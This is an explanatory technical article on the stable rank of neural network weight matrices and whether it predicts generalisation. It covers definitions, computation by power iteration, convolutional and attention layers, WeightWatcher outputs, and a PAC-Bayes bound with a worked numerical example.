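# Stable rank of weight matrices as a predictor of how well a deep network generalises

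## What is stable rank, and what is it supposed to predict?

Stable rank is a number that describes how unevenly a matrix stretches its inputs. It comes from numerical linear algebra, and machine-learning researchers apply it to the weight matrices of neural networks, the tables of numbers that training adjusts. They are interested in it because of a conjecture that, among networks trained for the same task, those whose weight matrices have low stable rank do better on examples outside the training set. If that held reliably, one could judge a network from its weights, without test data. Whether it holds depends a good deal on what "better" means and on which networks one compares.

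### A layer as a matrix

A feedforward network turns an input, such as the pixel values of an image, into an output through a sequence of layers. Sanyal, Torr and Dokania (2019), in *Stable Rank Normalization for Improved Generalization in Neural Networks and GANs*, describe each layer as two operations. The layer first multiplies the incoming list of numbers *a* by a weight matrix *W* and adds another list *b*, which gives *Wa* + *b*. It then applies a nonlinear function to each number, for example the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, and the class with the highest score is the prediction. Training changes *W* and *b* in every layer to improve the predictions on the training examples.

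Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that it sends to perpendicular output directions, stretching or shrinking each one by its own factor. These factors are the singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0. A matrix with singular values 4 and 1 turns a circle into an ellipse four times as long as it is wide. The ordinary rank is the number of singular values above zero. Roy and Vetterli (2007) point out in *The Effective Rank* that this number gives the dimensions that remain after the multiplication but doesn't describe the shape of the result.

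Two measures of a matrix's size follow from the singular values. The spectral norm is the largest of them, σ₁, and so the most that the matrix can lengthen any input. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, which equals the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. Stable rank is the square of the Frobenius norm divided by the square of the spectral norm:

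stable rank of *W* = (σ₁² + σ₂² + … + σᵣ²) / σ₁²

where *r* is the ordinary rank. There is another way to read the same formula. If the squared singular values are shares of a total, stable rank is one divided by the largest share. A matrix whose top direction holds half the total has stable rank 2, however the other half is spread.

Stable rank lies between 1 and the ordinary rank *r*. It is at least 1 because the denominator, σ₁², is also one of the terms in the numerator, and at most *r* because none of the numerator's *r* nonzero terms is larger than σ₁². It equals 1 when only one singular value is nonzero, and *r* when all the nonzero singular values are equal.

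Multiplying the whole matrix by a nonzero number multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same amount, so the stable rank does not change. This matters for ReLU networks without bias terms *b*, where doubling one layer's weights and halving the next layer's leaves every output the same. That rescaling changes both layers' Frobenius norms but not their stable ranks, so a raw norm is a doubtful guide to how the network behaves.

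### Rank, stable rank and effective rank

A matrix with singular values 4, 2, 1 and 1 has rank 4. The squares of the singular values are 16, 4, 1 and 1, which add up to 22, so the stable rank is 22/16 = 1.375.

Roy and Vetterli proposed a different count, the effective rank. It divides each singular value, without squaring, by the sum of them all, which in this example gives shares of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The entropy of these shares, −Σ *p* ln *p*, is zero when one share is everything and largest when all shares are equal. The effective rank is the exponential of the entropy, which is 1.213 here, giving about 3.36.

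The same matrix has about one and a third directions by stable rank and more than three by the entropy formula. Part of the difference comes from squaring the singular values, which increases the largest value's share of the total. Using squared values in the entropy formula lowers its result from 3.36 to 2.28. The rest of the difference arises because entropy depends on how the total is divided among all the directions, while stable rank depends only on the largest share. *Optimal Estimation of Schatten Norms of a rectangular Matrix* (2021) places such counts in families with an adjustable order, in which a lower order gives small singular values more influence. For squared singular values, order zero is the ordinary rank, order one is the entropy version, and stable rank is the limit as the order goes to infinity.

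| Singular values | Rank | Stable rank | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4, 2, 1, 1 | 4 | 1.375 | 3.36 |
| 4, 2, 1, 1, 0.01 | 5 | 1.375 | 3.39 |
| 10, and a hundred 1s | 101 | 2 | 89 |

The row with the extra 0.01 shows why researchers wanted a replacement for rank. Rank counts every singular value above zero, so even a tiny one raises it by a full unit. The extra 0.01 adds only 0.0001 to the numerator of the stable rank, raising the stable rank from 1.375 to 1.375006. Computers round numbers and training leaves noise in every weight, so singular values are hardly ever exactly zero, and a trained matrix nearly always has the maximum rank. *Stable Rank and Intrinsic Dimension of Real and Complex Matrices* (Ipsen and Saibaba, 2024) gives an extreme example in which each singular value is half the one before. Such a matrix has full rank whatever its size, but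 its stable rank never exceeds 4/3.

*Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) accordingly describes stable rank as insensitive to a long tail of very small singular values. This is true if the squares of those values add up to a small total. But layers of real networks can have thousands of singular values, and a thousand values of 0.1 would add 10 to the numerator in the example, raising the stable rank from 1.375 to 2.

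The matrix in the last row has one strong direction and a hundred weaker ones, yet its stable rank is 2, the same as that of a matrix with exactly two equal directions. A stable rank of 2 therefore doesn't mean that a layer uses only two directions. Ipsen and Saibaba use a matrix of this kind to show that stable rank does not obey the usual rules for rank. Deleting the column that contains the 10 lowers the rank from 101 to 100 but raises the stable rank from 2 to 100. A low stable rank is evidence that one direction dominates, but it doesn't establish that the others are dispensable.

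These counts behave differently in trained networks. In *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, Martin and Mahoney (2018) trained a small fully connected network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images in ten classes, and followed a layer with a 512 × 512 weight matrix. Its stable rank fell by about half, because the square of the largest singular value roughly doubled while the Frobenius norm barely changed. An entropy measure, scaled so that 1 is the maximum, fell only from about 0.92 to just under 0.91. The weight matrices kept their full ordinary rank in nearly every well-trained network they examined, so ordinary rank is useless for telling such networks apart.

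### Where the name comes from

Stable rank goes back to work on matrices too large to fit in a computer's memory. In *Sampling from large matrices*, Rudelson and Vershynin (2008; journal version 2007) studied how many randomly chosen rows are needed for a good low-rank approximation to the whole matrix. They proved that if rows are picked with probability proportional to their squared length, on the order of *r* log *r* rows are enough, where *r* is the stable rank, the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared spectral norm. The best earlier guarantee needed on the order of *r*² rows. The new bound depends on the matrix's height and width only through *r*, so a huge matrix with a small *r* needs only a small sample.

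Rudelson and Vershynin called *r* the "numerical rank" and described it as a stable relaxation of the rank, meaning that small changes to the matrix change *r* only slightly. Ipsen and Saibaba note that "numerical rank", "effective rank" and "stable rank" have all been used for this ratio. "Numerical rank" also commonly means the number of singular values above some small threshold, which is what Matlab computes, and "effective rank" is Roy and Vetterli's name for their entropy count. A statement that a network's "effective rank" fell during training may therefore refer to either *r* or the entropy count, and one can fall without the other.

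### Test error and the generalisation gap

A classifier's training error is the share of training examples that it gets wrong. Its error on new examples from the same source is what matters in use. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) stresses that nobody can calculate this error exactly, because it is an average over every example the source could produce. Practitioners instead estimate it on a test set, which consists of labelled examples not used in training. This estimate is the test error, and test accuracy is 100% minus the test error. The generalisation gap is test error minus training error.

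A network can have a small gap between training and test error and still perform worse than a network with a larger gap. Suppose network A gets 0% of its training examples and 8% of its test examples wrong, while network B gets 12% and 15% wrong. B's gap is 3 percentage points and A's is 8, but A is clearly the better one to use because its test error is lower.

Yang, Theisen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Evaluating natural language processing models with generalization metrics* that a measure that perfectly ranks networks by their gaps may still not rank them by test error, even when the training errors are known. For A and B, we would know that the training errors are 0% and 12% and that A has the larger gap, but A's test error could still be 8%, which is lower than B's, or 20%, which is higher.

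The problem disappears if every network in the comparison has the same training error, and many experiments on image classifiers are set up this way. For a contest on predicting generalisation, Jiang, Foret and colleagues (2020, *NeurIPS 2020 Competition*) trained the networks until they fitted their training images almost perfectly or reached a fixed training loss. When every network's training error is near zero, the generalisation gap is nearly equal to the test error. But language models' training error usually stays well above zero, and Yang and colleagues found that measures that rank these models' gaps well often rank the models in the reverse order of their test errors.

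The literature on stable rank uses both targets, the gap and test error. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro (2017), in *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Spectrally-Normalized Margin Bounds for Neural Networks*, proved an upper limit on how far test error can exceed a form of training error, which is something like the gap. The limit includes the stable ranks of the layers. Yang and colleagues list stable rank among the measures of model quality, by which they mean test error. Sanyal and colleagues act on a causal version of the idea and lower stable rank during training, in the hope of a network that generalises better. These are separate claims, and evidence for one can fail to support the others. For instance, a change in the training recipe might lower the stable rank and the gap independently. The two would then correlate, but forcing the stable rank down would not reduce the gap.

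The definition also doesn't determine whether a high or low stable rank is better. In *A Training-Time Diagnostic for Generalization via the Log-Alignment Ratio*, Shehper and Vaswani (2026) report the pattern that most researchers in this area expect, which is that networks that generalise well concentrate their computation on fewer directions than networks that overfit. But Ipsen and Saibaba cite work on recommender systems, which match users with products, where *higher* stable rank in the learned matrices is associated with better performance.

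### Judging a network without held-out data

A training-data-only measure is a score computed from only the trained network and its training set. In the 2020 contest, each entrant submitted a program that received a trained network and its labelled training images and returned one number, ideally larger for networks with a larger generalisation gap. The organisers used held-out images only to score the entries.

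Stable rank is a weights-only measure, so once training has finished, one can compute it without any examples. The training data still influence it through the weights. Training the same architecture from the same starting point on different images produces different matrices, usually with different stable ranks. Not needing the data is a considerable advantage with large language models because, as Yang and colleagues note, their training text is often web-scale and hard for outsiders to obtain.

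You can tell from a weight matrix which input direction it would stretch most, but not whether real inputs point that way. To capture this, the log-alignment ratio that Shehper and Vaswani study compares the size of a layer's outputs with the sizes of its weights and of the inputs that reach it. Computing it requires the training inputs but no held-out examples, so it is a training-data-only measure rather than a weights-only one.

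Generalisation theory takes the training data into account through the margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. If an image of a cat gets 5 for "cat", 3 for "dog" and 1 for "horse", its margin is 2. A negative margin means a wrong prediction. *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues, 2019) summarises a whole network by the margin that 10% of the training examples fall below, which is more robust than the smallest margin. Neyshabur, Bhojanapalli and Srebro proved a limit that combines stable ranks with margins, so computing it requires the labelled training set as well as the weights.

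Unlike stable rank, a validation set gives a direct estimate of error. It consists of labelled examples held back from training and used to compare networks. A network that gets 9% of them wrong will get roughly 9% wrong on similar new data. Holding examples back leaves fewer for training, which hurts when data are scarce. And if people keep adjusting a network after looking at its results on the held-out examples, information about those examples leaks into it. Martin and Mahoney give this problem as one reason to want other kinds of measures. A stable rank of 12 does not correspond to any particular error rate, so stable rank can at most put networks in the right order.

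The usual score for such an ordering is Kendall's tau. For every pair of networks, one checks whether the network with the higher stable rank also has the larger gap. Agreement counts +1 and disagreement −1, and tau is the average over all pairs. It is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones, and around 0 when the rankings are unrelated. Consider three invented networks, each with its stable rank averaged over layers:

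| Network | Stable rank | Training error | Test error | Generalisation gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 3 | 11% | 15% | 4 points |
| Q | 5 | 0% | 9% | 9 points |
| R | 8 | 0% | 6% | 6 points |

For the gap, the pairs P–Q and P–R are in the same order as their stable ranks and Q–R is not, so tau is (1 + 1 − 1)/3, or about 0.33. For test error, all three pairs are in the opposite order, so tau is −1. These networks mildly support the idea that low stable rank goes with a small gap, but contradict the idea that it goes with low test error. Tau also ignores the size of differences, so it would still be 0.33 if R's gap were 8.9 points instead of 6. Three networks are too few to prove much, because a measure that ordered them at random would have a tau of 0.33 or higher half the time. Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues trained more than 10,000 networks.

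## How is stable rank computed for a real network?

For a single matrix, the only hard part is finding the largest singular value, since the squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared entries. For a network, one computes the stable rank of each layer and combines the results. The final number can vary greatly depending on which matrix represents each layer and how the results are combined.

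### Finding the largest singular value

A full singular value decomposition gives every singular value, but stable rank needs only the largest. Power iteration finds it by repeated multiplication. For an *m* × *n* matrix *W*:

1. Draw a list *v* of *n* random numbers from a normal distribution and rescale it to length 1.
2. Compute *u* = *Wv*. The squared length of *u* is the current estimate of σ₁².
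3. Multiply *u* by the transpose of *W* (the same table with rows and columns swapped), rescale the result to length 1, and use it as the new *v*.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate hardly changes.

The starting list is a sum of parts along the perpendicular input directions that belong to the singular values. Each round multiplies the part along the *i*-th direction by σᵢ², so the part along the top direction grows fastest and eventually makes up nearly all of the list. Choosing the starting list at random ensures that this part isn't zero.

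A matrix with singular values 4 and 1 has a stable rank of 17/16 = 1.0625. If *v* starts with equal components along the two singular directions, the first estimate of σ₁² is 8.5, which gives a stable rank of 2. One more round lowers it to 1.066, and another to 1.0625. The estimate of σ₁² approaches the true value from below, so stopping too early makes the stable rank too high.

The speed of convergence depends on the ratio of the top two singular values. According to *Randomized matrix computations* (2024), the error in the estimate of σ₁² eventually shrinks by a factor of (σ₂/σ₁)⁴ per round. Each round leaves one sixteenth of the error if σ₂ is half of σ₁, but about 96% if σ₂ is 99% of σ₁, in which case cutting the error tenfold takes nearly 60 rounds.

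A small gap does less harm than this suggests. With singular values 4 and 3.9, the matrix stretches any mixture of the two directions by between 3.9 and 4, so even the evenly divided start gives a stable rank of 2, against a true value of 1.95. *Randomized matrix computations* also gives an error bound that doesn't require a gap. After *t* rounds, the expected relative error in σ₁² is at most (1 + ln √(2*n*) + ln *t*)/*t*. For *n* = 1,024, that is about 9% after 100 rounds and 1.2% after 1,000. Small gaps may be common in language models. *Analogies between Transformer Layers and Power Method* (2026) reports that the top two eigenvalues are usually almost equal in the layers of three model families, BERT, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. This is only weak evidence, because eigenvalues can differ from singular values.

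Each round of power iteration takes about 2*mn* multiplications, or 8.4 million for a 4,096 × 1,024 matrix. A full singular value decomposition takes some multiple of *mn*², and *mn*² is 4.3 billion for the same matrix. In *A Note On Estimating the Spectral Norm of A Matrix Efficiently*, Magdon-Ismail (2011) suggests using power iteration to compute stable rank (there called "numerical rank"), and reduces the number of multiplications for very tall matrices by running it on a random sample of the rows.

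Measuring during training can take even less computation, because the weights change little from one step to the next. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) ran a single round per training step, starting from the list left over from the previous step. *A preference for local interaction between layers emerges during training* (2026) trained 512 networks with each of two optimisers and logged the stable rank of every layer throughout. With the AdamW optimiser, this gave about 1,800 readings per layer in each network.

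### Convolutional layers

Most of the image classifiers in this literature use convolutional layers, which apply one small set of weights, the kernel, at every position of an image. For example, a layer might have a 3 × 3 kernel, 64 input channels and 64 output channels, where each channel holds one number per position. Each output number then depends on a 3 × 3 window of all 64 input channels, or 576 numbers. The kernel's 36,864 weights therefore fit into a 64 × 576 matrix, with one row per output channel. Miyato and colleagues use this reshaped kernel.

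The reshaped kernel describes what happens to one window. The whole layer turns 65,536 numbers into 65,536 others, and the matrix for that full linear map has 4.3 billion entries, nearly all of them zero. Sedghi, Gupta and Long (2018) found a way to compute all its singular values without building it, described in *The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers*. They take the Fourier transform of the kernel weights connecting each pair of input and output channels, which rewrites those weights as a combination of waves across the grid. This gives a 64 × 64 matrix for each of the 1,024 wave frequencies, and the singular values of all these matrices together are exactly those of the full map.

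The method takes two lines of code. For *m* channels and an *n* × *n* grid, its running time grows as *n*²*m*²(*m* + log *n*), compared with *n*⁶*m*³ for decomposing the full matrix. It assumes that the image wraps around at the edges and the kernel moves one position at a time (a stride of 1). Real layers usually pad the edges with zeros instead, so the result for them is approximate. *LFA applied to CNNs* (2025) develops another Fourier-based method, aimed at larger layers.

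*Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) reports no known practical algorithm for listing all the singular values of a convolution with a larger stride, so it uses power iteration to find the largest and smallest. Stable rank requires only the largest of these. *Using noise resilience for ranking generalization of deep neural networks* (2020) also applies power iteration directly to the convolution, which avoids writing out a matrix.

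With wrap-around edges and a stride of 1, each kernel weight appears in the full map once per grid position, so the squared Frobenius norm is the sum of the squared kernel weights multiplied by 1,024, the number of grid positions. For other layers, one can estimate the squared norm by feeding in lists of random +1s and −1s and averaging the squared lengths of the outputs, leaving out any bias term. *Randomized matrix computations* shows that the relative variance of this estimate is at most 2 divided by the product of the number of lists and the stable rank. With 16 lists and a stable rank of 20, the typical error is at most about 8%.

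The WeightWatcher software cuts the kernel into one 64 × 64 slice for each of the nine window positions and pools the singular values of all the slices into one list, instead of using the reshaped kernel or the full map. Two simple kernels show how much the choice of method matters. One copies each channel unchanged, and the other replaces each number with the sum of the nine numbers in the 3 × 3 window centred on it in the same channel.

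| Kernel | Reshaped, 64 × 576 | Nine slices, pooled | Full map, 32 × 32 grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy | 64 | 64 | 65,536 |
| Sum of nine | 64 | 576 | 7,282 |

The two kernels have the same stable rank when reshaped, but the summing kernel's is higher with pooled slices and lower with the full map. With wrap-around edges and a stride of 1, the spectral norm of the full map is between 1 and *k* times that of the reshaped kernel, for a *k* × *k* kernel. The stable rank of the full map is therefore between *n*²/*k*² and *n*² times that of the reshaped kernel, or between 114 and 1,024 times here. The two kernels in the table are at the extremes, with a spectral norm ratio of 1 for copying and 3 for summing, so no single constant relates the two norms. Sedghi and colleagues likewise describe the norms as often quite different. Miyato and colleagues, however, remark in a footnote that the spectral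 norm depends on stride and padding but that the answer differs only by a predefined constant.

The difference between the reshaped kernel and the full map may matter less in some uses. When Sedghi and colleagues limited the singular values of a 32-layer network during training, both methods gave the same best test accuracy. But that result comes from one network on one dataset, and the aim was to improve training rather than to rank finished networks.

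Both norms have to come from the same matrix. For a single-channel version of the summing kernel, dividing the squared Frobenius norm of the stored kernel (9) by the squared spectral norm of the full map (81) gives 0.11, but a stable rank can't be less than 1.

### Attention and normalisation layers

The attention layers of a language model contain query and key matrices, which control which words each word draws on, a value matrix, which controls what it takes from them, and an output matrix. Some software stores the query, key and value matrices stacked as one, so a script that goes through the stored weights will compute the stable rank of the stack, not of each matrix separately.

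Suppose the query and key matrices each have a squared Frobenius norm of 200 and a squared spectral norm of 100, while the value matrix has a hundred singular values of 1. Their separate stable ranks are 2, 2 and 100. Stacked into one matrix, they have a squared Frobenius norm of 500 and a stable rank between about 2.5 and 5, depending on how closely the top singular directions of the query and key matrices align. The combined figure barely reflects the value matrix's high stable rank.

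*A Controlled Study of Attention-Only Transformers* (2026) gives an empirical reason to treat the matrices separately. The stable ranks of the query and key matrices settled within the first quarter of training. Stable rank kept rising for much longer in the matrices that write new content into the model's running representation, such as the second matrix of each feed-forward layer. The choice of optimiser also changed the stable rank of the query and key matrices by a factor of two to three but did not affect that of the value matrix. *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) also plots the query, key, value and feed-forward matrices separately in each of 24 layers.

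Many image classifiers also use batch normalisation, which rescales each output channel to a standard spread and then multiplies it by a learned factor. After training, both adjustments are fixed, so one can fold them into the preceding matrix by multiplying each row by a constant. The network's outputs stay the same, but its stable ranks usually change. For example, a 2 × 2 identity matrix has a stable rank of 2, but multiplying its rows by 10 and 1 reduces the stable rank to 1.01.

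Jiang and colleagues fold batch normalisation into the weights before computing any measure, and *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) follows them. A good reason to do this is that batch normalisation cancels any rescaling of a row, so the relative sizes of the rows in the unfolded matrix are partly arbitrary. Some arbitrariness remains after folding, because single neurons in a ReLU network can also be rescaled without changing the network's output.

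### The stable rank of an untrained matrix

Training usually starts from random weights, and random matrices have a stable rank that depends on their shape. Suppose an *m* × *n* matrix has independent normal entries with mean 0 and variance *s*². The squared entries add up to about *mns*². For large matrices, random-matrix theory puts the largest singular value near *s*(√*m* + √*n*), which is the upper edge given by Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025), in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, in different units. Dividing, the *s*² cancels:

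stable rank ≈ *mn* / (√*m* + √*n*)²

For a square matrix, this is a quarter of the width. Some training recipes start with an orthogonal matrix, whose stable rank is its full width because its singular values are all equal.

| Untrained matrix | Stable rank | Divided by smaller dimension |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, 512 × 512 | 128 | 0.25 |
| Gaussian, 4,096 × 1,024 | 455 | 0.44 |
| Gaussian, 64 × 576 | 36 | 0.56 |
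| Orthogonal, 512 × 512 | 512 | 1 |

These values vary little from one random draw to the next. For a 512 × 512 Gaussian matrix, the square of the largest singular value typically varies by a percent or two.

The same stable rank can therefore reflect different amounts of change during training. Suppose a trained layer has a stable rank of 128. If it started as a 512 × 512 Gaussian matrix, its stable rank is the same as it was before training. If it started as a 4,096 × 1,024 Gaussian matrix, its stable rank has fallen by 72%, and if it started as a 512 × 512 orthogonal matrix, by 75%. Raw values from layers with different shapes or starting weights are not comparable.

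*Exploiting Explainable Metrics for Augmented SGD* (Hosseini, Tuli and Plataniotis, 2022) divides each stable rank by the matrix's smaller dimension, which keeps it between 0 and 1. Untrained layers still get different values, as the table's last column shows. Dividing each layer's stable rank by its value before training would make every layer start at 1, and reporting the change from that value would make every layer start at 0.

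Hosseini and colleagues also remove an estimate of the random noise from each matrix before measuring it. An untrained matrix is all noise by this estimate, so nothing is left to measure at the start of training, whereas the ordinary stable rank starts at 128 for a 512 × 512 Gaussian matrix. They treat a high value as a sign of a well-trained layer, which is the reverse of the usual expectation, but their measure differs somewhat from the ordinary stable rank.

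Another way to handle the starting weights is to subtract them and measure only what training added. For example, if a 512 × 512 Gaussian matrix is scaled to have a largest singular value of about 2, and training adds a change along a single direction with a singular value of 3, the largest singular value of the sum is about 3.33 by the formulas in Nishikawa and colleagues. The stable rank drops from 128 to about 47, while the change by itself has a stable rank of 1. If the change's singular value were below 1, the largest singular value of the sum would hardly move, and the stable rank would stay near 128. Subtraction reveals such changes but requires a copy of the initial weights, which people who download a finished model often don't have.

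### Combining the layers

The mean and the product of the layers' stable ranks can rank networks differently. Suppose network A has two layers with stable ranks 2 and 32, and network B has two layers with stable ranks 10 and 10. A has the higher mean, 17 against 10, but B has the higher product, 100 against 64. Doubling any layer's stable rank doubles the product, but it raises the mean most when that layer's stable rank is already large. For networks of equal depth, averaging the logarithms gives the same ranking as the product.

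Depth also affects the sum of stable ranks across layers. Ten layers with a stable rank of 5 add up to 50 and twenty add up to 100, but the mean is 5 in both cases. The bound behind the work of Sanyal and colleagues uses the sum, along with the product of the squared spectral norms, so it penalises extra layers. *In Search of Probeable Generalization Measures* (2021) corrects for depth and combines its layer scores using either a product or an L2 norm (the square root of the sum of squares). Hosseini and colleagues use a depth-corrected sum of squares to combine layer scores based partly on stable rank, and report that this works better than a simple mean.

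### What WeightWatcher reports

WeightWatcher is an open-source program for judging trained networks from their weights, developed in part by Charles Martin, co-author of the CIFAR-10 measurements in the previous section. Its documentation, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *The WeightWatcher tool for predicting the accuracy of Deep Neural Networks*, describes a table with one row per layer and a column for stable rank, plus a summary that averages each column. The program's main score, however, is "alpha", which comes from a separate theory about how the singular values are distributed. Alpha requires all the singular values, so the program computes a full decomposition instead of using power iteration.

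The column names in WeightWatcher tables can be misleading. In one table hosted on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, "spectral_norm" goes up to 0.2, while the largest singular value goes up to 0.45. Since 0.45² is about 0.2, the "spectral_norm" column holds the *squared* spectral norm. The "norm" column likewise holds the squared Frobenius norm, so dividing "norm" by "spectral_norm" gives the stable rank, and squaring them first gives the square of the stable rank.

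A sample summary in the documentation lists an average stable rank of 20.90. For the same layers, it lists the average base-10 logarithms of the squared Frobenius and spectral norms as 2.11 and 0.89. The difference, 1.22, is the average logarithm of the stable rank, which corresponds to a geometric mean of 16.6. This is lower than 20.90 only because it comes from averaging the logarithms of the stable ranks instead of the stable ranks themselves.

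By default, the program averages over layers, whereas the theory papers sum over them, and it does not multiply by spectral norms or account for margins as they do. The default settings also skip any matrix with fewer than 50 singular values, because fitting alpha needs at least that many. This excludes the final layer of a ten-class classifier, even though its stable rank is well defined.

For convolutions, WeightWatcher pools the slices, whereas *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* takes spectral norms from the full map using the method of Sedghi and colleagues. That study also adjusts every measure for the number of training examples, which WeightWatcher cannot do from the weights alone. WeightWatcher's handling of convolutions also varies by version. *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks* (Martin, Peng and Mahoney, 2020) used version 0.2.7,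 which reported each slice separately. Versions since 0.4 pool the slices by default.

WeightWatcher can also compare a trained network with its initial weights. It has an experimental option for LoRA, a fine-tuning method that leaves a model's original matrices unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices to each. The option measures only that product, which is equivalent to subtracting the starting weights. The table on Hugging Face appears to show this kind of measurement, since every matrix in it has rank 64 even though none has a dimension smaller than about 1,000. The stable ranks range from 1.95 to 30.3 and cannot exceed 64, whereas an untrained 4,096 × 1,024 Gaussian matrix would start at 455. Differences between these values and those of an ordinary model would therefore reflect the fine-tuning method more than how well either model generalises.

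## Why do generalisation bounds contain stable rank?

A generalisation bound is a proven upper limit on a network's error on new examples, computed from the network and its training set. The best-known bound that contains stable rank comes from Neyshabur and colleagues, who derived it by analysing how much random noise one can add to a network's weights before its predictions change. This bound is usually far above 100%, so it is useless as an estimate of the error rate. Reducing stable rank lowers the bound only if the spectral norms hardly rise.

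### The theorem

The theorem covers fully connected ReLU networks without bias terms. Suppose that a network has *d* layers with at most *h* neurons each, that no input is longer than *B* (the length being the square root of the sum of squares), and that the *m* training examples are independent draws from the same source as the new ones. Choose a margin γ and a small failure probability δ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training set, every choice of weights satisfies

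error on new data ≤ *L*(γ) + *C* √( [*B*² *d*² *h* ln(*dh*) · *P* · *S* + ln(*dm*/δ)] / (γ² *m*) )

- *L*(γ) is the share of training examples with a margin of γ or less.
- *P* is the product of the layers' squared spectral norms.
- *S* is the sum of the layers' stable ranks.
- *C* is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified.

*L*(γ) counts wrong predictions and correct ones within the margin γ, so it is at least as large as the training error. A larger γ shrinks the square root but increases *L*(γ). The inequality holds for all weights at once, so it applies to the trained weights even though they depend on the training examples.

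The product of the spectral norms times *B* is the greatest length the network's output could have, so the bound compares the margin with the largest possible output. *Explaining generalization in deep learning* (2021) describes this normalisation as critical. Multiplying the last layer by 10 makes every margin ten times larger without changing any prediction. A bound with γ but without the spectral norms would fall to a tenth of its value, and larger multipliers could make it as small as one liked. Including the spectral norms prevents this because their product also grows tenfold, which cancels the change in the margin.

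### How the proof works

The proof uses PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct"), which gives guarantees for networks with random weights. Before seeing any data, one picks a probability distribution over weights, called the prior. After training, one forms a second distribution by adding noise to the trained weights. The guarantee weakens as the two distributions move apart, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. More noise makes the distributions overlap more, which improves the guarantee, but too much noise ruins the predictions. Neyshabur and colleagues therefore look for the largest amount that doesn't ruin them.

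The proof first rescales the layers so that they all have the same spectral norm β, the geometric mean of the original norms. In a ReLU network, this doesn't change the outputs, *P* or the stable rank of any layer.

Next comes a limit on how far noise can move the output. Suppose the noise added to layer *i* has spectral norm *uᵢ*, which is at most β/*d*. The input to that layer has a length of at most *B*βⁱ⁻¹, so the noise changes the layer's output by at most *uᵢ* times that. Each later layer can stretch the change by its own spectral norm, plus a little for its own noise, and the ReLU never increases the distance between two lists of numbers. Adding up the contributions of all the layers gives

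change in output ≤ *e* · *B* · βᵈ⁻¹ · (*u*₁ + … + *u_d*)

where *e* ≈ 2.718 covers the extra stretching from the noise in later layers. The power is *d* − 1 because the noise in a layer passes through all the layers except its own matrix.

The noise consists of independent normal numbers with standard deviation σ. With probability at least one half, its spectral norm is at most σ√(2*h* ln(4*dh*)) in every layer. The proof requires the output to move by less than γ/4, so that the difference between two class scores moves by less than γ/2. A training example with a margin above γ then keeps a margin above γ/2 after the noise. In the other direction, if a noisy network classifies a new example correctly by more than γ/2, the original network also gets it right. This is how a guarantee about noisy networks becomes one about the trained network itself. The largest σ that meets the requirement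 is, up to a constant,

σ ≈ γ / (*d* · *B* · βᵈ⁻¹ · √(*h* ln(*dh*)))

The stable ranks appear in the last step. The prior is a normal distribution centred on zero with the same σ. The KL divergence between two normal distributions of the same shape is the squared distance between their centres divided by 2σ². The distance here is the length of the whole list of trained weights, and its square is the sum of the layers' squared Frobenius norms. Inserting σ gives a KL divergence proportional to

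(*d*² *B*² *h* ln(*dh*) / γ²) · β²ᵈ⁻² · (sum of squared Frobenius norms)

Since *P* = β²ᵈ, the last two factors equal *P* times the sum of squared Frobenius norms divided by β². Each term of that sum is a weight matrix's squared Frobenius norm divided by its squared spectral norm, which is its stable rank. Apart from a small logarithmic correction, the PAC-Bayes guarantee adds 4√(KL/*m*) to the training term, which produces the square root in the theorem.

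The prior must not depend on the data, but σ depends on β, which is known only after training. The proof therefore prepares a guarantee for each value on a grid of possible βs and requires all of them to hold at once. This adds only the small ln(*dm*/δ) term.

The Frobenius norm comes from the distance between the trained weights and the prior, and the spectral norm comes from the network's sensitivity to noise. The ratio of their squares is a stable rank because the prior is centred at zero. The prior could instead be centred on the initial weights, which are also independent of the data. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) write the bound this way in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*. The numerator is then the squared Frobenius norm of the *change* in the weights, but the denominator is still the squared spectral norm of the trained matrix. This ratio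 isn't a stable rank and can be less than 1. In the earlier example of a Gaussian matrix to which training adds one strong direction, the ratio is about 0.81, although the trained matrix has a stable rank of about 47.

*Towards A Unified PAC-Bayesian Framework for Norm-based Generalization Bounds* (Yi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) identifies two steps that can make the bound looser than necessary. The proof uses equal noise in all directions, although trained networks are much more sensitive in some directions than in others, and it controls the noise through its spectral norm, which can give a loose estimate. The paper lets the noise vary with the network's sensitivity and obtains bounds that are comparable or tighter.

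### A worked example

Consider a network with 5 layers of width 512, trained on 60,000 images of 28 × 28 pixels. If pixel values lie between 0 and 1, each image has a Euclidean norm of at most √784 = 28. Suppose every layer has a spectral norm of 2 and a stable rank of 20, the margin is 10, and *C* = 1.

The largest possible output has length 28 × 2⁵ = 896, which is 89.6 times the margin. The other factor is the square root of *d*²*h* ln(*dh*) times the summed stable ranks, divided by *m*. This is √(25 × 512 × 7.85 × 100 / 60,000), or 12.9. Their product is about 1,159, or about 150,000 with the constants in the proof. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the theorem gives no information about this network.

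| Change, with everything else the same | Complexity term |
|---|---|
| None | 1,159 |
| Halve every stable rank | 820 |
| Reduce every stable rank to 1 | 259 |
| Cut every spectral norm by a tenth | 685 |
| Use four times as many examples | 580 |

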